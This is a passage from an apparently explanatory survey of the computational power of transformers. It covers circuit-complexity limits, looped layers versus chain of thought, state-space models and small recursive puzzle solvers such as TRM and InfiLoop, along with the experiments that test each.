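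Doubling also solves state tracking. A regular language is a set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize in one pass. PARITY takes two states, and following the five cups takes 120. Each symbol in the string has a table that gives the next state for every current state. Two neighbouring tables combine into one of the same size, whereas rules with several premises grow when combined. Merrill and Sabharwal prove that depth proportional to log n is enough to recognize any regular language.

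More generally, the method works for any associative operation that a fixed number of layers can perform once. Multiplying Boolean matrices of a fixed size qualifies. It is unclear whether multiplying matrices of arbitrary whole numbers does, because the numbers grow with repeated multiplication.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, explain the role of depth by comparing a transformer to a large computing cluster. Many machines share the input, and each has a memory much smaller than the input. In every round, a machine can do any computation on what it holds and then exchange messages with the others, but it can send and receive only as much as fits in its memory. They prove that a transformer with R + 1 layers can reproduce any procedure of R rounds, because one attention layer can deliver all the messages of a round. Conversely,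 a cluster can reproduce an L-layer transformer in a number of rounds proportional to L. The first result requires a transformer whose width grows with the fourth power of each machine's memory.

Known algorithms for computer clusters thereby become designs for transformers. One of them finds the connected parts of a graph using a number of layers proportional to log D, where D is the greatest distance between two points in the same part. A compact graph therefore needs fewer layers than a long chain with the same number of points.

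The link also gives a lower bound, subject to a well-known conjecture about the problem of telling whether N points form one ring or two separate rings of half the size. Every point has two neighbours in both cases, so the cases look the same locally. The conjecture is that a cluster needs at least about log N rounds to tell them apart. If so, transformers of moderate width need depth proportional to log N, which is also sufficient. This is sharper than the TC0 bound, which rules out only a constant number of layers. It also holds however powerful the processing within each token is, because it depends only on the communication between tokens. The width must be limited because a token wide enough to hold the whole input could compute the answer alone.

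### Repeating a block

Every round of doubling performs the same operation, so one block of layers can be repeated for all of them. In Merrill and Sabharwal's design, the block has two layers for graphs and eight for regular languages, where nine more layers follow the last repetition. For 1,024 shuffles of five cups, the total is 8 × 10 + 9 = 89 layers, compared with 45 if every layer has its own weights. A layer with its own weights can have the round number built in, but a repeated block has to compute which tokens to combine in the current round. This requires division with a remainder, which takes seven layers using Merrill and Sabharwal's method. But the same weights work at every length, and a longer input needs only more repetitions.

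In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2025) use a block of only one layer, which composes n elements of a finite group in ⌈log₂ n⌉ loops. A group is a set of operations, such as the shuffles of five cups, in which any two operations combine into another from the set and each can be undone. The layer has two attention heads and a feed-forward network that in effect contains a multiplication table. For five cups, the network has one unit for each of the 120² = 14,400 possible pairs of shuffles, plus 42 others. The layer can be this small partly because its size depends on the length of the input. A hidden state has 54 numbers for 1,024 shuffles, and each doubling of the length adds three. Merrill and Sabharwal's weights, by contrast, do not change with length.

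Saunshi and colleagues also prove that a looped layer can reproduce an ordinary, deeper network. If the network has L layers of R distinct kinds, a single layer run L times can compute the same function by combining all R kinds side by side and selecting the right one at each loop. The combined layer has R times as many attention heads as one original layer, so looping saves weights only to the extent that the original layers repeat. The hand-built BERT has two kinds of layer, so a loop could replace it with about twice the heads per layer, however long the chain. For a model with 24 different layers, the loop would store about as many weights as the original and would run the heads of all 24 layers at every repetition while using only one layer's share.

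A third theorem shows that if a transformer writes m tokens of reasoning before it answers, a looped transformer can produce the same answer in m loops. The looped transformer's input ends with m blank tokens. In each loop, its block reproduces one forward pass of the original transformer, then fills the next blank with a hidden version of the token the original would have written. A counter keeps the earlier tokens unchanged. The block needs only a fixed number of additional layers.

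Loops are therefore at least as powerful as chain of thought given the same number of steps, as long as the chain-of-thought model always picks its most likely token. But simulating chain of thought with a loop can take much more computation. With 1,000 input tokens and 1,000 steps, a loop that recomputes every token makes 2 million token updates, while the chain-of-thought model makes about 2,000 because it stores its earlier results.

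### How much chain of thought adds

The power of chain of thought depends on how many tokens the model may write, relative to the length n of the input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes about T tokens can compute anything that a circuit of T gates can. Each written token gives the value of one gate. To compute a gate, the attention layers look up the values of its inputs among the earlier tokens, and the feed-forward network calculates its output. Each hidden state needs only about log n numbers, each stored in a fixed number of bits. Since every gate can depend on the one before it, the circuit can be up to T gates deep.

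A very short chain of thought adds almost nothing in theory. Suppose a transformer reads n tokens and then writes 2 log₂ n tokens, each either 0 or 1. It could write n² different texts, few enough for a polynomial-size circuit to try all at once. For an input of 1,024 tokens, the model writes 20 tokens, and there are about a million possible texts. For each text, copies of the transformer's own circuit check whether the model would have written each token after the ones before it. Exactly one text passes every check, and the circuit outputs that text's answer. All the checks run in parallel, so the depth stays constant and the problem stays in TC0.

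The argument fails for longer texts because n written tokens allow 2ⁿ possible texts, too many for any circuit of polynomial size to check. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), Merrill and Sabharwal had at first proved only that logarithmically many steps stay within the logarithmic-memory class L, which is a looser bound than TC0.

| Written steps | Steps for n = 1,024 | What the model can solve |
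|---|---|---|
| Proportional to log n | 10 | Only problems in TC0, as without writing |
| Proportional to n | 1,024 | Every regular language, including the five cups, but nothing that needs more than about n² time |
| Any fixed power of n | 1,048,576 for n² | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | – | Anything a computer can compute |

The results for the longer texts rely on simulating a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. The machine has a finite set of states and a head that moves along a tape, reading and writing one symbol at a time. In the simulation Kolaitis and Sengupta outline, each written token records what the machine does in one step. To work out the next step, the transformer needs the symbol now under the head, but no token contains the whole tape. It therefore adds up all the past moves to find where the head is, then finds the most recent step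 at which the head was in the same place and reads the symbol written there. Strobl and colleagues report that a number of tokens proportional to T is enough to simulate T steps of the machine. The stored numbers need about log(n + T) bits, which is enough to distinguish all the positions in the text.

Inference with several premises is in P, so some polynomial number of written steps is enough for it. If TC0 differs from P, this is a clear gain over a fixed number of layers. The result for short texts is less informative about real models. It shows that a constant-depth circuit could replace ten or twenty written steps, but the circuit may need a million copies of the model. A real model has a fixed size, and writing twenty steps can add twenty passes through its layers, which greatly increases the serial computation it can do.

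### Circuit depth and circuit size

Loops and written steps differ most on problems that have both serial and parallel parts. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2025) compares how each evaluates a diagram of dependent operations. A looped transformer can compute all the operations on one level in a single loop, so the number of loops is proportional to the number of levels. A model that writes its reasoning computes one operation per token, so the number of tokens is proportional to the total number of operations. For example, combining 1,024 shuffles in pairs takes 1,023 operations on ten levels, so it requires ten loops or 1,023 written tokens.

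The class TCᵏ consists of the problems that threshold circuits of depth proportional to (log n)ᵏ can solve. A transformer with about (log n)ᵏ loops can solve exactly these problems. Each loop can evaluate one level of a circuit, so the transformer can solve every problem in TCᵏ. It can't solve any others, because each loop is itself a circuit of constant depth, and stacking (log n)ᵏ of them gives a circuit of the permitted depth.

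With (log n)ᵏ written steps instead of loops, a transformer stays within TCᵏ⁻¹. For example, if k = 2 and the input has 1,024 tokens, the transformer writes 100 steps, which can be divided into ten stretches of ten. A constant-depth circuit can compute each stretch by trying every possible text of that length, so the whole computation needs only ten constant-depth stages. If TC¹ and TC² are different classes, some problem is solvable with (log n)² loops but not with (log n)² written tokens.

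| | Loops | Written steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repetitions to evaluate a circuit | Proportional to its depth | Proportional to its number of gates |
| 1,024 shuffles, combined in pairs | 10 | 1,023 |
| Reach of (log n)² repetitions | All of TC2 | At most TC1 |
| Width that the proofs use | Up to the size of the circuit | About log n |
| Random choices between steps | None | One per token |

The proofs that loops add power allow the hidden states to grow as a power of n and allow a different network for every input length. In effect, the network has a processor for each gate on a level. Feeding hidden vectors back as inputs gives the same power under the same conditions. Merrill and Sabharwal avoid the growing width in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025) by adding padding tokens instead, and they use one set of weights for all input lengths. In both approaches, either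 the width or the amount of padding has to grow along with the number of loops.

The number of repetitions is also a doubtful measure of total computation, because a loop recomputes every token while a written step computes only one. Xu and Sato defend it as a measure of waiting time, because writing a token mostly involves fetching stored results from memory, which leaves much of the hardware idle, and a loop uses that hardware more fully. With polynomially many repetitions, loops lose their advantage on yes-or-no problems, since both loops and written steps can then solve every problem in P.

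Written steps can run a randomized algorithm, because a language model usually samples each token at random from its predicted probabilities. This gives them a different kind of advantage over a loop, which makes no random choices between one output token and the next.

Xu and Sato illustrate the difference with approximate counting. Consider a logical formula such as "x and y, or not x and z". It has three variables, so we can test all eight combinations of true and false and find that four satisfy it. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations. For formulas of this type, a randomized sampling method can estimate the count in polynomial time, to within any chosen percentage and with any chosen level of confidence. No deterministic method is known to achieve the same accuracy in polynomial time. Xu and Sato prove that if randomized methods can approximate some counts of this general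 kind that deterministic methods cannot, then written reasoning can solve counting problems that loops cannot, even with polynomially many repetitions.

The assumption behind this theorem is much less secure than the one behind the limits on fixed depth. Many complexity theorists expect that any problem solvable in polynomial time with randomness can also be solved in polynomial time without it. If they are right, deterministic methods can do the approximate counting too, and the theorem has no application. In addition, the advantage comes from the random choices rather than from writing out steps. A looped transformer that received random bits as part of its input could run the same algorithm, because every other step is deterministic.

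A model can also combine looping with chain-of-thought. In *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers*, Zhou and Lu (2026) construct a model that runs its block L times for each token it writes and performs one step of a simulated machine in each loop. This reduces both the number of written tokens and the required context window by a factor of L compared with the same simulation without loops.

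Each loop can read stored results from earlier tokens only if the same loop stored them. The third loop, for example, cannot read what the second loop stored at earlier tokens. Zhou and Lu solve this by keeping the simulated machine's memory in queues of carefully chosen lengths. With three loops per token and a queue of length 31, the symbol the machine needs always entered the queue 30 steps earlier, which is exactly ten tokens back in the same loop. The construction assumes that the stored results already contain the input in the right arrangement, and it does not count the computation needed to put the input there.

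The written text then shows only every L-th step of the simulated machine. With L = 10, the text would show 100,000 steps of a million-step computation. Zhou and Lu conjecture that real models could also skip steps in their written reasoning, so the length of a chain of thought would no longer indicate how much serial computation took place. They also expect such reasoning to be hard to learn from text, because the training data would contain no examples of the hidden steps.

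### Recurrent models with the same limit

A state carried from token to token does not always add serial steps, and the update rule of state-space models such as Mamba explains why. The rule is hₜ = Aₜhₜ₋₁ + bₜ, where Aₜ and bₜ depend on the current token. In Mamba, Aₜ only multiplies each entry of the state by a number aₜ. After three tokens, an entry has the value

h₃ = a₃a₂a₁h₀ + a₃a₂b₁ + a₃b₂ + b₃.

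Each term is a product of numbers that come directly from the tokens, and no term depends on the result of another. Threshold circuits can multiply n numbers and add up the results in constant depth. They can therefore compute the recurrence in constant depth, however long the text is.

William Merrill, Jackson Petty and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that common state-space models can solve only problems in TC0. Although these models appear to keep a running state, they fail to follow the five cups if TC0 differs from NC1, for the same reason that fixed-depth transformers do.

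If Aₜ can rearrange the entries of the state, a state with five entries can represent the cups, and each token can apply one shuffle. The order of the multiplications then matters, and computing the product of many such matrices is the same NC1-complete problem as composing the shuffles. Loosening the restrictions on Aₜ is therefore enough to go beyond TC0, even though the update is still linear.

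DeltaNet, another linear design, needs only a small change to follow the cups. Its update uses matrices of the form I − βkkᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, k is a unit vector that depends on the token, and β is a number between 0 and 1. If β can go up to 2, the matrix can swap two entries of the state. For a state with two entries, k = (1, −1)/√2 and β = 2 give a matrix with zeros on the diagonal and ones elsewhere, which swaps them. Any shuffle of five cups takes at most four swaps, so four such matrices per token are enough. DeltaProduct, a 2025 extension, applies several of these matrices per token. Older recurrent networks, which apply a nonlinear function to the state at every token, can also follow the cups.

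Recurrent models have a second limitation, unrelated to TC0. Sanford and colleagues study a task called k-hop, which starts from the last letter of a text. The model finds an earlier occurrence of that letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats the search from there, k times in all. A transformer of moderate size can do this with depth proportional to log k. Recurrent models, including Mamba, cannot do it efficiently. They read the text once from the beginning, but which parts the search needs depends on the last letter, so they would have to keep much of the text in their state. A network can therefore have enough serial steps and still fail because its memory is too small.

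### The parallelism tradeoff

In *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, Merrill and Sabharwal suggested that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. This follows almost by definition. Suppose hardware can compute all the hidden states for a text of any length in a fixed number of parallel steps, each consisting of additions, multiplications and similar operations on polynomially many numbers. Threshold circuits can perform each step in constant depth, so they can also perform the whole computation in constant depth. The parallelism that makes training on long texts fast therefore limits the model to problems in TC0.

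Giving up a little parallelism is enough to get past this limit, if the usual assumptions hold. During training, designs such as DeltaProduct can combine their matrices in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on, which takes 20 rounds for a million tokens. This is the same doubling shortcut as before, and it is enough for the five cups. A transformer that loops about log n times gives up a similar amount of parallelism. Nonlinear recurrent networks give up much more because there is no general way to combine their steps in pairs, so a million tokens may take a million sequential steps.

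Chain of thought avoids the conflict between serial computation and parallel training when a model learns from existing written reasoning. All the tokens are available from the start, so the model can train on them in parallel. It needs to work serially only when it writes its own reasoning. Reinforcement learning loses part of this advantage because it trains the model on its own attempts, which the model must first write token by token.

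## Experiments on small networks with a known number of steps

The proofs show that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. To test whether it does, researchers train small networks from scratch on artificial tasks that take a known number of dependent steps. They generate all the data, so a network cannot have learned the answers from another source, and they can keep exactly the cases they want to test out of the training data.

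### Following shuffles without written steps

Merrill and Sabharwal trained ordinary transformers on a version of the five-cups problem that uses only the 60 shuffles that take an even number of swaps, which are just as hard to compose as all 120. Each shuffle is one token, and after every token the network has to output the combined shuffle so far. In one series of networks, they varied the depth from 6 to 24 layers at a width of 512. In the other, they varied the width from 128 to 1,024 with 6 layers. For each network, they recorded the furthest point in the sequence at which it was still right at least 95% of the time.

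Two formulas fit the results closely. At width 512, following n shuffles takes about 4.8 log₂ n − 15.8 layers. With six layers of width w, a network follows about 7.2 log₂ w − 41.7 shuffles. Five more layers therefore double the length, while doubling the width adds only seven shuffles. The formulas give these values:

| Layers | Width | Shuffles followed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 128 | 9 |
| 6 | 512 | 23 |
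| 6 | 1,024 | 30 |
| 12 | 512 | 55 |
| 24 | 512 | 313 |

The number of weights in a layer grows with the square of the width, so six layers of width 1,024 have about as many weights as 24 layers of width 512. The 24-layer network follows ten times as many shuffles. If the second formula held far beyond the measured range, a six-layer network would need a width of about 7 × 10¹⁴ to match the 24-layer network.

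Merrill and Sabharwal used the best of three to eight runs at each depth, so these figures show what training can achieve rather than what it usually achieves. Training on long sequences from the start did not work at all, so the networks had to begin with sequences of two shuffles and move on to four, eight and so on. The paper's main text says the longest sequences had 1,024 shuffles, but its appendix says 128 or 512.

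The trained networks did better than the hand-built design from the proofs, which can handle only 16 shuffles with 24 layers. An explicit design can therefore use far more layers than a trained network needs at ordinary lengths, although trained networks, unlike the designs, sometimes make mistakes.

### Training with written steps

Li and colleagues compared networks with and without a chain of thought on four tasks. One task, adding numbers and taking the remainder after division by 7, does not need serial computation. The others were composing shuffles of five objects, evaluating a circuit gate by gate, and repeatedly squaring a number and taking the remainder after division by a prime. In the last task, starting from 3 with the prime 7 gives 2, 4, 2 and so on.

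A network that writes its steps can read back its results, and its training data contain the intermediate answers as well as the final one. To separate these two advantages, Li and colleagues trained a third group of networks to predict the same intermediate answers without being able to read them back. All the networks had a width of 512 and received a million training updates, each on 64 new examples.

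On the three tasks that seem to need serial computation, the networks with written steps always did best, by a wide margin when they had few layers. On the shuffles, the other networks mostly scored about 20%, as expected from guessing a number from 1 to 5. Training on the intermediate answers was therefore not enough, and the gain must come largely from feeding them back in as input. Written steps also helped with long additions, so a benefit from them does not prove that a task is serial.

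Differences in training may explain the failure on shuffles despite Merrill and Sabharwal's success. Li and colleagues wrote each shuffle as seven tokens and trained on full-length sequences from the start. A score near 20% thus reflects the difficulty of learning the task in this form as well as the limits of a shallow network. In principle, a network could also skip most of the steps in the squaring task, because with a prime p the result after n squarings depends only on the starting number and the remainder of 2ⁿ after division by p − 1. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their version does not meet the conditions under which cryptographers consider repeated squaring hard to parallelize.

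### Looped layers and separate layers

Saunshi and colleagues tested whether additional layers need their own weights. In their first task, networks sum as many as 32 three-digit numbers. The second is the chained look-up task from Sanford and colleagues, with 256 letters drawn from an alphabet of four. The third uses assignments such as "a := 4" and "b := a + c", with all arithmetic modulo 7. Each answer depends on others up to four levels deep.

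| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 0.0% | 99.6% (12 rounds) | 100.0% |
| 32 chained look-ups | 49.0% | 99.5% (6 rounds) | 99.6% |
| Assignments | 24.5% | 73.2% (8 rounds) | 73.2% |

On all three tasks, repeating a layer worked almost as well as adding new ones, with a sixth to a twelfth of the layer weights. Only depth made a large difference. The networks completed 32 look-ups in six layers, so they must have learned a method faster than one look-up per layer, such as the doubling that the proofs describe. On the assignments, four separate layers reached 71.3%, so adding depth beyond the problem's four levels helped little, and something other than depth kept every network below 74%.

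Addition is in TC0, so a single layer's failure at it does not follow from the proofs. A constant number of layers is enough in theory, but addition evidently requires more than one layer of this size.

In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) found a task on which looped networks did better than networks with separate layers. The prompt lists the links of a 16-point ring in random order, and the network has to name the point a given number of links, from 1 to 15, beyond a starting point. The network can go either way round the ring, so no answer takes more than eight steps. A training run counts as successful if the network reaches 80% accuracy at every distance.

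At the learning rate the researchers first chose, a network that applied a block of four layers eight times succeeded in all five training runs, while a network with 32 separate layers never did, although it had eight times as many parameters. (The learning rate controls how much training changes the weights at each step.) Blocks of two or eight layers, repeated to the same total depth of 32, succeeded in at least four of five runs, but a block of 16 layers applied twice never did. No network with a total depth of eight or less succeeded.

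A lower learning rate removed most of the difference:

| Learning rate | Four layers, eight rounds | 32 separate layers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 5 of 5 runs | 0 of 5 runs |
| 0.0003 | 5 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| 0.0001 | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At the highest rate, the separate layers also succeeded in two of five runs when the researchers trained three of the middle layers to also predict the answer. The separate layers could therefore represent a solution, and looping made it easier to find. Neither design did well on a ring of 32 points, where going backwards does not help. The looped network learned distances up to six links in one of three runs, and the separate layers never learned distances beyond one link.

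### What happens in each round

Every intermediate point on the ring is known, so Sesodia and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to identify each point from the network's hidden states after each layer.

The looped network moved round the ring gradually. When it had a four-layer block and eight rounds to follow eight links, the probes detected roughly one new point per round, although the first link took about two rounds and a later round covered two links. With 16 rounds for the same distance, a network usually still covered one link per round, finished by the twelfth round and then stopped. With only four rounds, it covered several links in each. Training thus adapts the number of links covered per round to the number of rounds available.

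The network with 32 separate layers, trained at the learning rate that worked for it, behaved differently. On four-link questions, the probes found none of the points beyond the start in the first 25 layers. All three intermediate points and the answer then appeared between layers 26 and 30. The network therefore did not use most of its layers to follow links one by one.

A probe can detect information that the network never uses, so Sesodia and colleagues also intervened in the computation. They gave the looped network two prompts with the same ring but different starting points, and partway through they copied the hidden states at the answer position from one prompt's computation into the other's. The network then completed the walk that the copied states came from. In two of three runs, this happened every time when the states were copied after the second round. In the third run, it did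 not happen every time until they were copied after the sixth. The evidence is weaker for prompts with different rings, where the copied states led to the expected point in only one of five runs.

### Combining facts stored in the weights

In the experiments so far, the prompt contained every fact the network needed. A language model often has to combine facts it learned in training, as in "the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*". The performer is John Lennon, and Lennon's spouse is Yoko Ono. This takes only two steps, but the network must retrieve both facts from its weights.

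Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 invented facts about 2,000 entities. The training data also included two-step questions with answers, about seven for each fact, but 5% of the facts were left out of these questions. After 14,000 training steps, the network got more than 99% of its training data right, but it correctly answered at most 9.2% of new two-step questions about the other 95% of facts. After training about 50 times as long, it answered almost all of them correctly. Improvement long after a network has fitted its training data is called grokking.

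The network never improved on questions that combined two of the held-back facts, even after two million training steps. It could recall each fact on its own but could not combine them.

Wang and colleagues examined the network's layers and found that the lower ones retrieve the first fact and the upper ones the second. Because each layer has its own weights, the upper layers need their own copy of every fact they retrieve. In training, they learn only the facts that appear as the second step of some question, and the held-back facts never do. This also explains why the network eventually stops memorizing. To memorize everything, it must store about 314,000 items (40,000 facts and 274,000 answers), whereas two copies of every fact come to 80,000. Training tends to favour the more compact solution in the long run.

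If this explanation is right, the problem should disappear when the network can retrieve both facts from the same layers. Wang and colleagues tested this with questions that compare two entities, such as which of two people is older. The network can retrieve both ages at once in its lower layers, and it learned to compare facts that it had seen only individually.

Looping has a similar effect, because every round uses the same weights. In *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026), Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues repeated the two-step experiment with a block of four layers. The block failed completely on the held-back facts when it was used once. It learned to combine them after about 7,000 passes through the training data when it was used twice, and after about 2,000 when it was used four times. An ordinary network of eight separate layers, the same depth as two rounds, never got any of these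 questions right. It identified the intermediate entity only from the seventh layer on, too late to retrieve the second fact.

Of these experiments, this one is the strongest evidence for recurrence over additional layers, because both networks have the same depth and the ordinary one fails however long it trains. But the ordinary network fails to learn a solution it could represent, since eight layers have room for two copies of each fact. The failure also depends on facts that never appear as a second step in training, which may be less common in ordinary text than in an artificial dataset.

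The account of grokking is less certain. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026), which studied a transformer with shared weights, found that on familiar kinds of question, the network follows the same path to its answers before and after grokking. On this view, the long training connects memorized facts to a method the network already has, rather than building a new one.

### Running more rounds than in training

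A looped network can run for more rounds than it did in training, which might let it solve longer problems. Kohli and colleagues tested this with chains of facts about 200 entities. Training started with two-step chains and added longer chains whenever the network reached 95% accuracy.

A four-layer block trained with six rounds learned chains of up to 13 steps, and one trained with eight rounds learned chains of up to 16. Neither could go much further without more rounds than it had in training. With additional rounds, the six-round network reached 17 steps and the eight-round network reached 24. When both trained only on chains of up to 12 steps, they reached 14 and 19, so part of the eight-round network's advantage comes from the number of rounds in training rather than from its longer training examples. Networks trained with four rounds or fewer gained nothing from additional rounds.

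Varying the number of rounds at random between two and eight during training worked best overall. A network trained this way needed 1.3 million updates to learn chains of up to four steps, but only a few thousand more for each further step. Finding the rule was evidently much harder than learning to apply it more times.

Ordinary networks of 8, 16 and 24 layers learned longer chains than a 4-layer network, but shorter chains than looped networks of the same depth. None of them could handle chains longer than those in training.

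Running more rounds eventually worsens the network's predictions. Kohli and colleagues measured how far the network's score for the correct answer exceeded its score for the best wrong one. This margin rose to a peak and then fell with further rounds, and the peak was lower for longer chains. In the network with varied rounds, going beyond 15 gave no further improvement on long chains. A stopping rule is therefore useful, and a common one is to stop when the prediction hardly changes from one round to the next. In these experiments, that rule often stopped the network too early, because the prediction could stay the same for a while when confidence was still low. Also requiring high confidence gave better results.

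All these results also depend on the starting weights. Kohli and colleagues set some weights in each layer to zero, so that at first a round leaves the hidden states unchanged. With the usual random starting values, one of five runs with five rounds solved longer chains with additional rounds and stayed stable, one stayed stable but gained nothing, and three got worse as the rounds went on. The starting values may also explain some of the advantage that Sesodia and colleagues found for looped networks in the ring experiment, because they set the same weights to zero in those networks but not in the ones with separate layers.

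### Shortcuts

Kohli and colleagues seemed to get a much better result in an early version of their experiment, in which networks trained on chains of up to 40 steps did well on chains of 80, even with only four rounds in training. But in that dataset, several entities could lead to the same one, so chains with different starting points tended to merge. After many steps, the last few relations almost determined the answer. When the researchers replaced single hidden states in a 60-step example, only changes near the end of the chain had much effect on the answer, because the network had learned to predict it from the last few relations. In the final version, each relation pairs every entity with a different one, so chains never merge and the answer depends on the whole chain.

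The BERT that Zhang and colleagues trained on logic problems also learned a shortcut, relying on patterns such as the number of rules. They argue that such patterns are inherent in logical reasoning, not a flaw in one dataset. Adding a rule can make more statements provable but never fewer, so in almost any collection, problems with many rules tend to have more provable statements. The researchers also say that these patterns are hard to remove from the training data because they can be countless and very complicated.

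Other shortcuts are exact. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022), by Bingbin Liu and others, studied machines with a fixed number of states that read a text one symbol at a time. A transformer can often reproduce T steps of such a machine with far fewer than T layers. For some machines, including the one for PARITY, the number of layers needed does not depend on T. In the experiments, ordinary training found such shortcuts.

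A shortcut that is exact at one length may fail at another. Suppose a network has trained on strings of up to 40 bits and determines PARITY by counting the 1s. It has to learn that a count of 1 is odd, 2 is even, and so on up to 40. No training string has a count of 41, so the network may get that count wrong. A network that switched between two states at each 1 would avoid this problem, because it would perform the same operation at the 41st 1 as at the first.

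High accuracy at the lengths used in training is therefore poor evidence that a network works step by step. Testing at longer lengths helps, but the results on 80-step chains show that this can also be misleading.

### Puzzle solvers trained on a thousand examples

A family of small looped networks uses the same ideas to solve puzzles. The correct solutions are known in advance, but the number of steps needed to reach them no longer is. In 2025 Guan Wang and others introduced the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which has 27 million parameters and learns from about a thousand examples. It has two recurrent modules, one of which updates more often than the other.

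*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) replaced both with a single two-layer network with seven million parameters, the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). TRM keeps a current answer and a separate working state, and updates them in turn. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (Li, Muhtar and colleagues, 2026) presents InfiLoop, which is about the same size as TRM but changes how each round passes its result to the next.

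The main tests are Sudoku-Extreme, Maze-Hard and two versions of ARC-AGI. Sudoku-Extreme is a collection of very hard 9 × 9 Sudokus, and a solution counts only if every cell is right. In Maze-Hard, the solver must find the shortest path through a 30 × 30 maze. In ARC-AGI, the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and apply it to a new grid, and it has two attempts.

| System | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
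|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM | 7 million | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| InfiLoop | 7 million | 97.9% | 87.4% | 49.1% | 13.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.8% | 1.3% |

*Generative Recursive Reasoning* (2026) goes too far in concluding from such results that single-pass models cannot solve these puzzles "regardless of capacity". Networks that predict the answer directly score 0% on Sudoku-Extreme and ARC-AGI-2, but that result covers only the particular networks tested. Theorems about growing inputs don't apply to a 9 × 9 grid either, because its size is fixed. DeepSeek-R1 also scored 0% on Sudoku-Extreme although it writes long chains of thought, so a lack of serial steps cannot explain its failure. Specialized training on Sudoku probably accounts for much of the small networks' advantage.

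InfiLoop trained on 1,000 Sudoku puzzles, but each appeared in 1,000 variants, made by exchanging digits and using the symmetries of the grid, so the training set had about a million examples.

ARC Prize, the organization behind ARC-AGI, analysed HRM and concluded, according to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), that its results on ARC-AGI come mainly from the outer refinement loop, in which the network repeatedly revises its answer. The two-part hierarchy that gave HRM its name seems to matter little. A version with only the faster module does about as well as the full model, and the Universal Reasoning Model, a plain looped transformer, does better on ARC-AGI.

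However, *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) reports that follow-up analyses of HRM give substantial credit to two ingredients besides recurrence, the added variants of training examples and deep supervision. Deep supervision compares the network's answer with the correct one after each stretch of rounds, not just at the end. It resembles the training of middle layers that helped the 32 separate layers on the ring task.

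Another experiment suggests that most of the loops can be replaced for mazes and ARC-AGI, but not for Sudoku. *Towards One-Loop Inference for Looped Language Models* (2026) tests a shortcut that predicts a late hidden state and then runs only the final loop, which is about eight times as fast as running 16 loops. On Maze-Hard, TRM scored 86.1% with the shortcut and 86.6% with all 16 loops. On ARC-AGI-2, a looped solver called CHARM scored 35.1% with the shortcut and 36.0% without it. On Sudoku-Extreme, however, the shortcut lowered InfiLoop's score from 92.3% to 71.5%, slightly below the 72.3% it reached by running two loops.

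### Extra rounds that undo a solution

More rounds can also undo a correct solution. Li, Muhtar and colleagues ran TRM and InfiLoop on Sudoku-Extreme for 72 updates of 26 layers each, or 1,872 layers in all. TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% of puzzles after 468 layers and then fell to 58.1%. InfiLoop kept improving and reached 90.9%.

The losses came from overwriting correct cells. In the second half of the run, TRM changed about a fifth of its correct cells to a wrong digit at least once, compared with 2.4% for InfiLoop. Of the puzzles that both networks had solved, TRM had lost the solution to 19.7% after 36 more updates, while InfiLoop had lost none. After TRM found a solution, its hidden state settled briefly and then began to change again.

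The reason, according to Li, Muhtar and colleagues, is that each round in TRM replaces the whole state with its new output. If a round makes a mistake, the earlier and better state is gone. InfiLoop moves only part of the way:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

Here hₜ₋₁ is the old state, zₜ is the new output, and γₜ is a number between 0 and 1. TRM corresponds to γₜ = 1. InfiLoop computes γₜ by scoring each new output and comparing that score with a total of earlier scores, in which older ones count for less. γₜ averages about 0.40 while InfiLoop is still searching, jumps to 0.91 in the round that completes the solution, and then falls to 0.56.

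Nobody trained the score to recognize correct solutions, but it was higher for grids with fewer wrong cells. The typical score was 7.25 for a fully correct grid, 2.75 for one with 20 wrong cells and −0.58 for one with 33. Without the score, accuracy fell by six to seven percentage points.

TRM does not always decline with extra rounds. In a later test, a version trained with Jolicoeur-Martineau's published recipe reached 83.65% after 24,960 layers, up from 73.6% under the standard procedure. The version that declined had used InfiLoop's loop schedule in training. So training, as well as architecture, can affect whether extra rounds help or harm. InfiLoop gained little from the added depth, scoring 92.4% after 3,744 layers and 92.7% after 24,960. On the hardest puzzles, with 60 empty cells, it solved only about 60% after 1,872 layers.

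A looped network can also get stuck on a wrong answer. *Thinking with Looped Flows* (2026) describes networks whose state stops changing at that point, so further rounds cannot correct the error. One remedy is to run several copies and use the answer from the one that stops first. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* reports that this method solves 97% of Sudoku-Extreme, which suggests that a long search is often a sign of a wrong answer.

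### ARC-AGI scores next to language models

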